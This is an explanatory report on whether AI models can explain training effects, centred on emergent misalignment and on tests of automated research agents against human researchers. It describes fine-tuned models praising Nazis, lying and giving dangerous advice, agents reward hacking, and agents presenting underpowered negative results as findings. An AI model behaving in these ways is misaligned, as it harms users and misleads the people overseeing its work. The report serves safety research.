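# Can AI models explain why training produces the behaviours it does? The evidence, compared with human researchers

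## What counts as explaining a trained behaviour

Large language models, which run assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn their behaviour from data instead of having it programmed line by line. To make these models safe, researchers need to know why a training procedure produces a particular behaviour, such as flattering users or lying to them. Language models now do some of this research themselves. They propose explanations, design and run training experiments, and write up the conclusions. To judge their work against that of human researchers, we first have to decide what counts as an explanation, and one much-studied case shows why this is harder than it looks.

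### How training shapes a model

When training starts, a network's parameters, the numbers that describe its internal connections, are random. A large model has billions or even trillions of them. In pretraining, the network guesses the next word in a snippet of text, and a separate algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the right word slightly more likely. This process repeats trillions of times, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*. The pretrained network can continue almost any text, including a chess game, a forum quarrel or a politician's speech. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that continuing such text well requires some model of the speaker and what they want.

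Post-training then uses examples, preferences or rewards to shape how the model behaves. Developers supply dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust the parameters until the assistant's replies come closer to what they want. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset.

The people who run these procedures choose the data, the objective and the algorithm, but not the resulting parameters. The objective scores replies to the training examples, and many different parameter settings can score well on those examples while producing different replies to other prompts. Researchers can record every number in a model and every internal response to a prompt, but, as Quanta Magazine notes, these data give them little ability to predict the reply to a new prompt. Removing a part of the model to see what changes can also mislead them. A part can matter even though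 removing it changes nothing, because sometimes several groups of components do the same job, and sometimes other components take over when one is switched off.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer containing a security hole. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers gave no warning of it. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. Experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict it (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, 2026).

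The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. In most studies, a second language model grades each answer from 0 to 100, and coherent answers that score below 30 for alignment count as misaligned.

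In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI got the same effect as with insecure code by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Correct advice on the same subjects did not have this effect. The researchers also produced it with reinforcement learning, in which the model sees no bad examples and only receives a reward for answering badly.

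Betley and colleagues included two control datasets. One kept the users' requests and replaced the insecure answers with secure ones. The other kept the insecure answers and changed the requests, so that the user explicitly asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment in the original tests.

### Rival explanations

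There are four current explanations, which overlap in places. A model could provide evidence for more than one of them, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Why the misbehaviour spreads | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Insecure code that nobody wanted is evidence of a malicious or careless author. Training shifts the assistant towards that kind of character, on every topic. | The character exists inside the model before fine-tuning. A good reason for the same code removes the effect. |
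| Efficiency | General harmfulness is an easier solution for training to reach and keep than harmfulness on one topic. | A model can learn the narrow behaviour alone, but only under extra pressure. |
| Overlap | Changes that serve the narrow task happen to govern unrelated behaviour too. | The author's apparent motive matters little. Spreading the same amount of bad data over more topics dilutes the effect. |
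| Similarity | Fine-tuning mostly changes answers to prompts that the original model represents much like the training data. | Distance from the training data forecasts misbehaviour, and the format of the data matters. |

The classroom control seems to clearly favour the persona explanation. The answers contain the same code, and only the apparent motive differs. The overlap explanation, at least in its simplest form, gives no reason to expect a difference. Its defenders could reply, though, that the user's message also affects every parameter update.

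Work from 2026 has complicated the control. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the classroom dataset and, as before, found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. But when they wrapped the same questions in text resembling the training prompts, in which a teacher prepares class materials for legitimate purposes only, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. In the same wrapper, models trained on secure code stayed near zero, as did GPT-4o trained on the classroom data, at 0.3%. Nobody has explained why GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o differ. Nadaf, working with a smaller open model of 14 billion parameters, did not find the original pattern of more misalignment from the insecure dataset than from the classroom version. Misalignment reached 1.8 to 5.2% after training on the insecure dataset and 4.5 to 8.0% after the classroom version. The first training step did push the model harder towards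 misaligned answers when the code came without the classroom justification, but the difference was about 7% of the push that both datasets shared. A stated good purpose clearly has some effect, but it does not simply prevent training on insecure code from causing misalignment.

Evidence from inside the models supports the persona explanation more strongly. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many separate features. They picked 1,000 candidates whose activity had risen, out of 2.1 million features, then raised each one artificially and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes the dominant feature as most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in web text.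 Raising it makes the original model misbehave, and lowering it makes the fine-tuned models behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found comparable features in four open models and pushed aligned models to misalignment rates of up to 62% by raising single features. They then searched a million web documents for text related to these features and repeatedly found stories of villains and domination.

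But emergent misalignment probably involves more than the activation of a single villain persona. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some features become less active after the harmful fine-tuning, and that reactivating them also repairs the model. Many of the features that best repair the model have only a limited ability to cause misalignment when turned down.

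Nadaf ran the most direct test of whether such a structure is necessary. Before any harmful fine-tuning, he extracted a "persona subspace" from a model, a small set of internal directions that separate a reckless speaker from a careful one. He then blocked those directions throughout the fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while blocking random directions left the rate at 27.5%. However, the model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice it was being trained to give. The intervention may therefore have removed the ability to play a bad character at all, which would prevent misalignment under several of the explanations. Nadaf also tested the dilution prediction by spreading a fixed quantity of bad data over four topics. Measured by the probability the model assigns to misaligned answers, the mixture moved the model further than the overlap explanation would suggest,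 but the effect was small, it reversed on a closely related measure, and the graded answers did not reliably confirm it. All of these results come from one author's work on one model.

A good experiment also supports the efficiency explanation. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, an earlier research update, describes models that give bad medical advice but otherwise behave normally. Training them required a penalty for any drift from the original model's answers outside medicine. When Soligo and colleagues compared the narrow and broad solutions, the broad one fitted the training data better and was more robust to disturbances. This explains why training would favour the broad solution once both are available, but not why the broad solution is efficient in the first place. One natural answer would be that the model already has a villainous persona from pretraining.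 The overlap explanation offers a different answer. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) mentions a geometric account by Minegishi and colleagues based on superposition, the tendency of networks to store many features in overlapping directions, so that strengthening one can strengthen its neighbours.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona explanation outright. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the centre of the fine-tuning data inside the original model, and compared this with how evil the fine-tuned model's answers were. Prompts closer to the centre tended to get more evil answers, with an average correlation of -0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they instead told a model to act evil, they found no consistent pattern. They also rewrote bad advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content,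 and misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. In one model, removing the internal "misalignment direction" taken from an insecure-code version raised the misalignment rate of a bad-medical-advice version from 4.5% to 15.3%, which counts against the view that one shared direction lies behind all cases.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the cause remains open. The explanations make competing predictions, but each rests on a different mixture of code, data, models and training settings, so nobody can yet test them against one another. Across eight models and 13 datasets, they also found that fine-tuned models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate misbehaved in different ways, some through deception and others through, for example, dangerous advice, so two laboratories that report the same rate may be explaining different behaviours.

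### Methods, predictions and causes

In this report, a training explanation is a claim about which feature of the data, objective or procedure causes a trained model's behaviour, stated so that an experiment could refute it. Finding a training method that works and correctly predicting a result are both easily mistaken for explanations.

Emergent misalignment has had a working remedy since 2025. OpenAI took the version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code and trained it further on secure code, and misalignment fell to 0% after 120 examples. A developer could use this method without any view on the role of personas. Its success also does not favour one explanation over another, since good data could restore a character, undo an overlap or change the answers to similar prompts.

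Without an explanation, it is also hard to know where a remedy will stop working. Dubiński and colleagues tested another proposed remedy, mixing ordinary helpful chat into the insecure code used for training. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. But when that model was instructed to format its answers as Python strings, 25% were misaligned. Retraining afterwards on 10,000 chat examples worked far better, though 0.41% of answers were still misaligned under the same instruction. These experiments did not retest OpenAI's recipe, which used secure code, but they show that a model can do well on the usual questions and still be misaligned when prompted differently.

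Prediction fails as a substitute for explanation for a different reason. The correlation Li and colleagues found between distance and misbehaviour is strong, although they averaged prompts in groups and reported each model's best-performing layer, both of which make it look stronger. Even a perfect correlation would only show that distance predicts where misbehaviour appears, not why there is any. The secure-code control uses the same user requests as the insecure dataset, so every test prompt is equally far from both sets of requests, yet only the insecure dataset produces misbehaviour.

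Nadaf's first-step measurement is another example. It predicted how far training would move the model on each group of questions, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80, for both the classroom dataset and the insecure one. Nadaf interprets it as mainly measuring how easily the model moves on each question under any training.

A causal explanation differs from both because it requires an experiment that changes the supposed cause, holds the rest fixed, and could have come out the other way. The classroom control and the rewriting of advice as code are both experiments of this kind. The most common kind is an ablation, in which researchers remove one component and see whether the effect depends on it. Even a good ablation supports only a limited claim. Raising a persona feature shows that the feature can cause misaligned answers, but not which property of the training data raised it.

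### How an automated researcher works

An automated researcher is a language-model agent that proposes ideas, writes and runs experiments and reports conclusions with little or no human help. The language model alone only produces text. A scaffold, the software around the model, gives it tools, memory, instructions and a working loop. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, and their set-up is a fair picture of the loop in its fullest form:

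1. People supply a question and the limits. Here these were six days, $3,000 of credit for calls to the language model, further credit for computing hardware, a virtual machine and the open web.
2. The agent reads earlier work and proposes hypotheses.
3. It chooses or builds datasets and decides what to compare with what.
4. It writes the code, runs the experiments and repairs what breaks.
5. It reads the results and decides whether to continue, repeat the experiment or abandon the idea.
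6. It writes a paper, submits the draft to other AI systems for review, and revises or runs more experiments in response.

Many tests use a shorter loop, in which the agent changes something, reads its score and tries again. The tasks are outcome-gradable, meaning that a program can score success without judging the reasoning. This loop is well suited to finding methods that work, but it doesn't require the agent to be right about why they work.

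An AI agent's decision to abandon a hypothesis deserves particular suspicion. Kirgis and colleagues found that their agents dismissed hypotheses based on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, then presented underpowered negative results as findings.

### Statistical power

Power is the probability that an experiment detects an effect that really exists. It rises with the size of the effect and the amount of data. Suppose a researcher, human or not, tests 100 hypotheses of which 10 are true, with a false-positive rate of 5%. The 90 false hypotheses then yield 4.5 false alarms on average, whatever the power. The true ones fare very differently:

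| | 80% power | 30% power |
|---|---|---|
| True hypotheses that pass | 8 | 3 |
| False hypotheses that pass | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| True hypotheses discarded | 2 | 7 |
| Share of passing hypotheses that are true | 64% | 40% |

At 30% power, most of the reported discoveries are wrong, and seven in ten true hypotheses are discarded. An automated researcher that runs ten times as many experiments of the same quality makes ten times as many errors of each kind.

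Small tests can easily miss rare behaviours. If a fine-tuned model gives misaligned answers 2% of the time, a test of 50 independent answers will show none in about 36% of cases. With 400 answers, that chance falls below one in a thousand. Real answers are not fully independent, since ten replies to one question provide less information than one reply to each of ten questions. Two training runs on the same data can also produce different results. Partly for that reason, Dubiński and colleagues trained seven copies of GPT-4.1 for their classroom experiment. Domingues and colleagues had over a hundred combinations of model and dataset to cover, and trained each once.

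### Unequal comparisons with people

Any claim that an agent did better or worse than human researchers depends on the time and resources each side had. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had six days, while the original researchers had spent months on their questions. In other comparisons, people may get a few days while many copies of an agent work in parallel around the clock. Giving both sides equal hours would not make the comparison fair, because an agent can write and launch far more code in an hour than a person can. Equal spending would favour whichever side is cheaper.

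Being able to iterate matters at least as much. An agent that sees its score after every change can make hundreds of small corrections, some of which will fit the quirks of the test, while a person who submits one idea and sees the score once cannot. A fairer comparison would give both sides the same access to the score, then rank them on data that neither has seen.

The number of attempts also matters. Kirgis and colleagues warn that a developer can generate papers cheaply, submit many and announce the acceptances. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, 20 submissions would produce at least one success 88% of the time. That success would be genuine, but it would reveal very little about the other submissions.

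The method of grading can also distort the results. In the test by Kirgis and colleagues, the original authors judged the agents' papers. They knew the subject best, but they also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Blind review avoids that problem but is noisy. When two separate committees reviewed the same papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Automatic scoring removes personal preference and most of the noise, but it grades only the result. It also encourages reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

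## Expert ratings of ideas and predictions of training results

Researchers can judge a hypothesis without having the agent run the whole study. They can ask experts to rate the proposal, or ask the model to predict an experiment's result and then check the prediction against the real result. Most of this work concerns methods rather than explanations of training, but it does test whether a model can think of ideas worth testing and tell which are likely to work. An automated researcher needs both skills.

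### Blind ratings of research ideas

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Of these, 49 wrote a research idea and 79 reviewed ideas, including 24 who did both. Every idea had to propose a new way of prompting, or instructing, an existing language model, on one of seven topics such as bias, coding or factual accuracy. This restriction kept the projects cheap enough for other people to carry out later, but it also excluded ideas that need large-scale training, which would have been the most relevant to this report.

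The competing agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. It looked up related papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas for each topic, discarded near-duplicates, which left about 200, and ranked those in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. A language model then rewrote all the proposals, human and AI, in the same style. In a small test, experts did no better than chance at telling the human proposals from the AI ones.

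Each idea received two to four blind reviews, with scores from 1 to 10. Si and colleagues also included a third group, in which the first author picked the best AI ideas instead of using the agent's ranking.

| Average score | Human ideas | AI ideas, ranked by the agent | AI ideas, picked by a researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
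| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI ideas' lead in novelty was too large to put down to chance in all three analyses, which treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The differences in feasibility and expected effectiveness could have been due to chance. The AI ideas had a clear lead in overall score only when they were hand-picked, and only in two of the three analyses, so the agent seems to have been better at producing good ideas than at recognising them.

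The human writers probably did not submit their best ideas. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea specifically for the study, and they spent 5.5 hours on average. They ranked it in about the top 43% of their past ideas. The comparison is therefore between a researcher's typical idea and the top AI ideas from a pool of thousands.

The reviewers also disagreed a great deal. When Si and colleagues split them into two halves, the halves agreed on which ideas were best and worst 56.1% of the time, where chance is 50%. By the same measure, reviewers of finished papers agreed 66.0% of the time at NeurIPS and 71.9% at ICLR, another leading conference. The overall scores correlated strongly with the excitement scores (0.85) and hardly at all with the feasibility scores.

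### The same ideas after execution

In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out ideas from the first study, 19 written by people and 24 by the AI agent. Each researcher chose preferred topics and then received an idea at random, without knowing whether a person or the agent had written it. They spent 103 hours on average and submitted their code and a short paper. A pool of 58 experts then reviewed the results blind.

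| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas fell significantly more than the human ideas on all four scores. Afterwards the human ideas were ahead on all four, but with only 43 projects that lead could be due to chance. The lead is significant for most scores if each of the 181 reviews counts as independent evidence, but that is hard to defend because each project had four or five reviews. The evidence is therefore stronger for the AI ideas' larger fall than for the human ideas' lead.

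Poor execution doesn't seem to explain the fall. Reviewers gave both groups nearly identical marks for code quality and for how faithfully the project followed the original idea. The people carrying out the projects changed about three experimental details in each. In six AI projects, they used automatic grading instead of the human judges originally proposed, which weakened the evidence, but the result holds without those six.

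The reviews suggest a simpler reason, which is that people who read only a proposal tended to assume the method would work and said how exciting that would be. Reviewers of the finished papers could see that one method hardly improved on a basic prompt, that another used far too much computing power, or that the experiments lacked a serious comparison with earlier methods.

Part of the fall may also come from which ideas were in the follow-up. The 24 AI ideas had scored 6.00 for expected effectiveness, above the 5.5 average for AI ideas in the first study, while the 19 human ideas had scored slightly below their group's average. Unusually high or low scores tend to move back towards the average on a second measurement. If we start from the first study's averages, the AI scores fall by about 1.4 points and the human scores by 0.3. The difference is then about 1.0 point, compared with the reported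 1.8.

Even so, for most scores the ratings before execution correlated only weakly with the ratings afterwards, and for the excitement of AI ideas the correlation was moderately negative. This matters for training explanations because they also start as proposals that sound plausible to experts. The agent used a 2024 model, so its scores are weak evidence about current systems. But better models don't remove the reviewers' difficulty in judging untested ideas, because that is a human limitation.

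### Overlap with existing papers

A high novelty score may only mean that the reviewer didn't know the earlier work. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) told 13 experts to assume that AI-written research documents contained plagiarism and to search for the source. The 50 documents were 36 new proposals from a slightly cheaper version of Si and colleagues' agent, four sample proposals from the original study, and ten papers by The AI Scientist, an automated research system.

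The experts scored each document from 1 to 5. A 5 meant that the method matched one or two earlier papers part by part, and a 4 meant that it combined large parts of two or three papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the earlier papers' authors, who confirmed the overlap for 12 of the 50 documents (24%). The figure rises to 36% if it includes cases where the authors could not be reached.

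One confirmed case was "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", a sample proposal from Si and colleagues' study. It matched a 2023 paper on measuring a language model's uncertainty, but used new terms, such as "resonance graph" for the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix". The reviewers in the original study missed the match, although 80 of their 298 reviews linked to earlier papers as evidence that an idea was not new.

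Automatic checks also missed much of the copying. The agent's own check searches a database of papers and asks a language model whether any result is too similar, and it removes only about 1% of proposals. Gupta and Pruthi tested this kind of check on 480 proposals they had made by paraphrasing existing papers. Language models recognised the copying in about 89% of cases when given the original paper, but in only 51% to 69% when they had to find it themselves. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, caught none of the 36 proposals the researchers gave it.

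The study has no human comparison group, so nobody knows how often experts with the same instructions would find similar overlap in proposals written by people. The instructions may also have made the experts too suspicious. In four cases the earlier paper's authors lowered the expert's score by at least two points, although the confirmed figure already accounts for this.

Overlap with earlier work matters less for an explanation than for a supposedly new method, because a correct explanation is still correct if someone has already published it. But overlap affects what a test measures, since a model that repeats a published explanation may be unable to explain a behaviour that nobody has studied. Tests of prediction have the same problem, because a model may recall the result instead of predicting it.

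### Predicting which idea works better

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave models descriptions of two ideas with the same goal, such as two ways of breaking a model's safety training, and asked which would perform better. Both ideas in each pair came from the results of a single conference paper, so that differences between laboratories would not affect the comparison. The winner was the idea that did better on most of that paper's benchmarks (standard tests). The researchers used 1,585 pairs for testing, after human checkers had corrected errors, and another 6,000 for training.

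Without fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose correctly in about 52% of cases. Other general-purpose models did little better, even with a literature search tool. Fine-tuning on the 6,000 past results raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to 77%.

Wen and colleagues showed the model each pair of ideas twice, swapping the order, and gave credit only if it chose the right idea both times. Guessing independently each time would score 25%, rather than the usual 50%. A model that scores 52% may therefore have some ability to predict which ideas work, but often change its answer when the order changes.

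Twenty-five NLP researchers predicted the results for 45 of the pairs. Five people with relevant experience judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right for 22 pairs, or 48.9%, about the same as chance. Choosing the most accurate person for each topic after the fact raises this to 60.0%. The fine-tuned system was right for 29 pairs, or 64.4%. The paper calls the system's lead over the majority vote a large margin, but the difference is seven pairs, which could plausibly be luck. The system's 77% on the full test is much firmer evidence of skill, but no human experts took that test.

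To rule out memorised results, Wen and colleagues made sure that at least one idea in every test pair had appeared after GPT-4.1's training data ended in June 2024. The literature search could only find papers from before that date. They also tested the system on 33 comparisons from Si and colleagues' execution projects, which were unpublished at the time, and it got 21 right (63.6%). This is the cleanest control for memorisation, but the sample is small, and random guessing would get at least 21 right about 8% of the time.

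The researchers also tested whether the system relied on shortcuts. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not mislead it. They had a language model suggest hundreds of other shortcuts, such as preferring the more mathematical idea, and kept 289 for testing. Accuracy averaged 81.3% when the shortcut favoured the right answer and 68.5% when it favoured the wrong one. The system may therefore rely somewhat on such features, but it clearly uses other information too.

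Wen and colleagues did not report calibration, meaning whether predictions made with 80% confidence, for example, are right 80% of the time. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) later used their private test set as evidence that models trained for this task can transfer the skill to new fields.

When the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on outcomes alone, it predicted with 77% accuracy but gave no reasons for its predictions. Accuracy was only 48% when they trained it to write out its reasoning before answering. They suspect that the reasoning used for training was poor, because GPT-4.1 had produced it while performing near chance.

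### Predicting results from code

*Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models complete programs rather than short descriptions, which leave many details of an experiment open. The tasks came from MLE-bench, a collection of past competitions on the machine-learning contest website Kaggle. AI agents had written 895 different programs for 26 of these tasks, which gave 18,438 pairs. For each pair, the model read the task, both programs and a written report on the data, then chose the program it expected to score higher and stated its confidence.

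DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%. Random guessing would have scored 50%, and always choosing the more complex program 50.8%. The only comparison with people is one case in which humans preferred a large neural network and the model correctly chose a simpler method.

Because agents wrote the programs, the models could not have memorised their scores. But the competitions are old and public, so a model might still have memorised which methods won. Another control helps to show how much the models used the data. With the programs and the task description but no data report, accuracy was 56.7%. Adding a mismatched report left it at 56.8%, while the right report raised it to 61.3%. So more than half of the advantage over chance did not depend on the report, and could come from general knowledge about which methods tend to work or from memory of the competitions. The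 rest depended on matching the method to the data.

Agents usually compare programs by running them and testing them on a portion of the data that they have set aside. Zheng and colleagues found that this identified the program with the better final score only 72.2% of the time. Predicting the better program without running either one is about halfway between chance and that figure in accuracy, and it takes seconds instead of hours. Prediction works less well when there are more options. When asked to rank five programs, the model put the best one first 31.1% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

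Accuracy rose with the model's stated confidence. The researchers used this in an agent that proposes ten changes at a time, predicts how they will compare, and runs only the most promising one. It reached its best performance about six times as fast as an agent without this step. Confidence ratings can be useful in this way even if they are too high or too low overall.

### Predicting the size of a change

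Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked more recent models for numerical predictions. Three models proposed and implemented changes to working programs for eight Kaggle tasks. The researchers asked for half of the changes to improve the score and for the other half to look reasonable but make it worse. Five models then read the current program, its score, the proposed change and the new code, and predicted the new score. After the researchers excluded failed runs and unusable answers, 269 changes remained.

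The researchers used R² to measure how closely predictions followed results. An R² of 0 means there is no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. Claude Opus 5.5 did best with 0.49, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 0.41 and GPT-6 Astra with 0.38. Two models with openly available parameters, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, reached only 0.18 and 0.13. Using a simple statistical model, the researchers estimate that making the change Opus 5.5 ranks highest would give about 70% of the gain from the best available change.

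Opus 5.5 also predicted the direction of the change correctly 82% of the time, and Kimi K3 did so 69% of the time. Always predicting a decline would have been right about 57% of the time, judging by how often each model's proposals improved the score.

Accuracy varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5's predictions had an R² of 0.94 for identifying toxic comments, but 0.39 for recognising dog breeds. In one dog-breed experiment, GPT-6 Astra proposed a much stronger penalty on large parameter values, expecting the score to get worse. Opus 5.5 also predicted a large decline, but the score improved by almost as much.

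Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. For a given real change in score, Opus 5.5's predictions moved by only 61% as much on average, and the other models' by less. But this does not show poor calibration, because an unsure forecaster should make cautious predictions, which will on average be smaller than the largest real changes. Calibration depends on how large the real change is when a model predicts a change of a certain size. We can calculate this from the published figures by dividing each model's R² by its equivalent of the 61%. The real change was about 80% of the predicted one for Opus 5.5 and between 60% and 75% for the other models, so by this measure the predicted changes were somewhat too large.

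The study tested new changes on old competitions and had no separate control for memorised results. In one competition, the task was to predict which online requests for a free pizza would succeed, and one proposed change added a column with the name of the person who gave the pizza. Opus 5.5 correctly predicted a huge improvement. It may have inferred that a name in this column practically gives away the answer, or it may have drawn on memorised discussions of the competition. Either way, the better score would not mean that the program had become better at judging requests.

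The researchers also made no comparison with humans, and they ran each change only once, so part of the unexplained variation may be random. All eight tasks were small, and none involved training a language model. This matters because the surprises in post-training are often about behaviour, such as emergent misalignment, which human experts failed to predict. None of these three studies asked a model to predict what new behaviour a training set would produce.

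### Discovering scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, to quantities such as its size and the amount of training data. One well-known example is:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Developers fit such formulas to small training runs, then use them to decide how to spend money on large ones.

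Haowei Lin and colleagues built SLDBench to test whether agents can discover these formulas. An agent receives the results of completed experiments and has to find both the form of the formula and its constants. A program then uses the formula to predict larger runs that the agent has not seen. The updated version of the test scores these predictions as follows:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average result)

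A perfect formula scores 1, one that always predicts the average result scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. Unlike the R² in Bansal and colleagues' study, this R² is also lower when predictions are consistently too high or too low.

Lin and colleagues' agent, SLDAgent, searched through possible formulas and ways of fitting them. *SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which Lin co-wrote, reports that the agent's formulas extrapolated better than established formulas devised by people on the tasks tested. The agent was not compared with researchers who had the same data and goal. People may also have preferred a simple formula whose constants they could interpret over a more complicated one with a smaller error.

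The new version has 30 harder tasks and tests eight current agent systems. When the agents received all the data, their median scores were between 0.72 and 0.75, compared with 0.46 for a standard formula fitted automatically. But Meng and colleagues kept only tasks on which the standard formula scored 0.8 or less, which favours the agents in this comparison. No human researchers attempted the tasks.

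In a second setting, the agents had to choose which results to see, and each result had a price based on the cost of the original experiment. Median scores fell to between 0.24 and 0.57. The share of attempts that did no better than predicting the average, or gave no usable answer, rose from 11.4% to 31.7%. Agents that bought all the results did about as well as before, which suggests that scores fell because agents chose results poorly. The agents preferred cheap experiments, mostly at small scale, where rival formulas often give nearly the same predictions. In one case, an agent studied a few types of model in detail and assumed without checking that the others would follow the same curve. Claude Opus 5.5 did best while typically spending only about 4% of the full cost, so cheap experiments can be enough if the agent chooses them well.

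This setting comes closer to the work of explaining a result, because the agent has to find experiments on which competing hypotheses disagree. But even a formula that passes the test may say nothing about cause. Suppose that loss really depends only on the amount of data, so that L = E + B/D^β. Suppose also that a laboratory always uses 20 units of data per parameter, so that D = 20N. Substituting this into the formula gives:

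L = E + B/(20N)^β = E + C/N^β, where C = B/20^β

An agent given only the models' sizes can discover this second formula. The formula will perfectly predict the results of the laboratory's larger runs as long as the laboratory keeps the same ratio of data to parameters. But a developer who made the model larger without adding data would see no improvement.

The hidden runs in such a test are usually set up in the same way as the visible ones, so successful extrapolation doesn't expose the mistake. An experiment that changes the size of the model and holds the data fixed would expose it. The agents in SLDBench v2 can only choose from experiments that somebody has already run, so they can use this one only if the original researchers ran it.

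When experiments vary model size and data separately, the formula can correctly predict how the loss will change if a developer changes one of them. This is causal knowledge, but only of how large the effect is. The exponents α and β come from fitting a curve, and several different accounts of how networks learn could produce the same values. The loss is also an average over a great deal of text, and a model can begin to flatter or deceive its users without noticeably changing that average.

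## Rediscovering published findings about language models

A rediscovery test covers a whole research project instead of one step. The agent receives a published study's research question, but not its design or conclusions. It plans and runs its own experiments and reports what it found, and researchers check whether it reached the published findings. Because the answer already exists, nobody has to work out whether a new claim is true, but the test also cannot show whether an agent could discover anything new.

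*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is a test of this kind, built from 30 studies of how language models behave, most of them from leading machine-learning conferences. It leaves out studies that need large-scale training, so most of its tasks are about how an already trained model responds to prompts. The results are therefore indirect evidence about whether AI models can explain the effects of training, although some of the ten extra tasks require the agent to train networks itself.

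### How a paper becomes a task

A language model first turns each paper into a tree of questions. The root is the paper's broadest question, and below it are the narrower questions studied to answer it. Every branch ends in a specific experiment with its own dataset, method, measure of success and published result. Human annotators checked five of these trees against the papers and gave average scores of 4.8 to 5.0 out of 5.

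The researchers then choose an experiment behind one of the paper's main figures or tables and give the agent a question one level broader than that experiment. If they gave the agent the experiment itself, it would have little to do except write the code.

One task comes from *Lost in the Middle*, a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues in which a language model answers questions using a long list of documents. The agent must find out how the model's accuracy depends on where the relevant document is in the list. It gets the data and the measure of accuracy, but decides for itself how many documents to use, where to put the relevant one and how many trials to run. Liu and colleagues found a U-shaped curve, with accuracy highest when the relevant document is at the start or end of the list and lowest when it is in the middle.

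In one run, the agent gave GPT-3.5 Turbo lists of 20 documents and tested each position 200 times. Accuracy averaged 53% for the first five positions, 43% for five in the middle and 45% for the last five. The agent reported that accuracy was highest for early information and lowest in the middle, with a mild recovery at the end that was too small to rule out chance.

### Scoring conclusions claim by claim

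To score a run, a language model splits the agent's conclusion into separate claims, each stating one testable result such as a trend or a difference. It does the same with the passage of the paper that reports the finding. It then decides which of the agent's claims the paper supports, and which of the paper's findings the agent missed. This gives three scores:

- Precision = the agent's correct claims / all the agent's claims
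- Recall = the findings the agent recovered / all the findings in the paper
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

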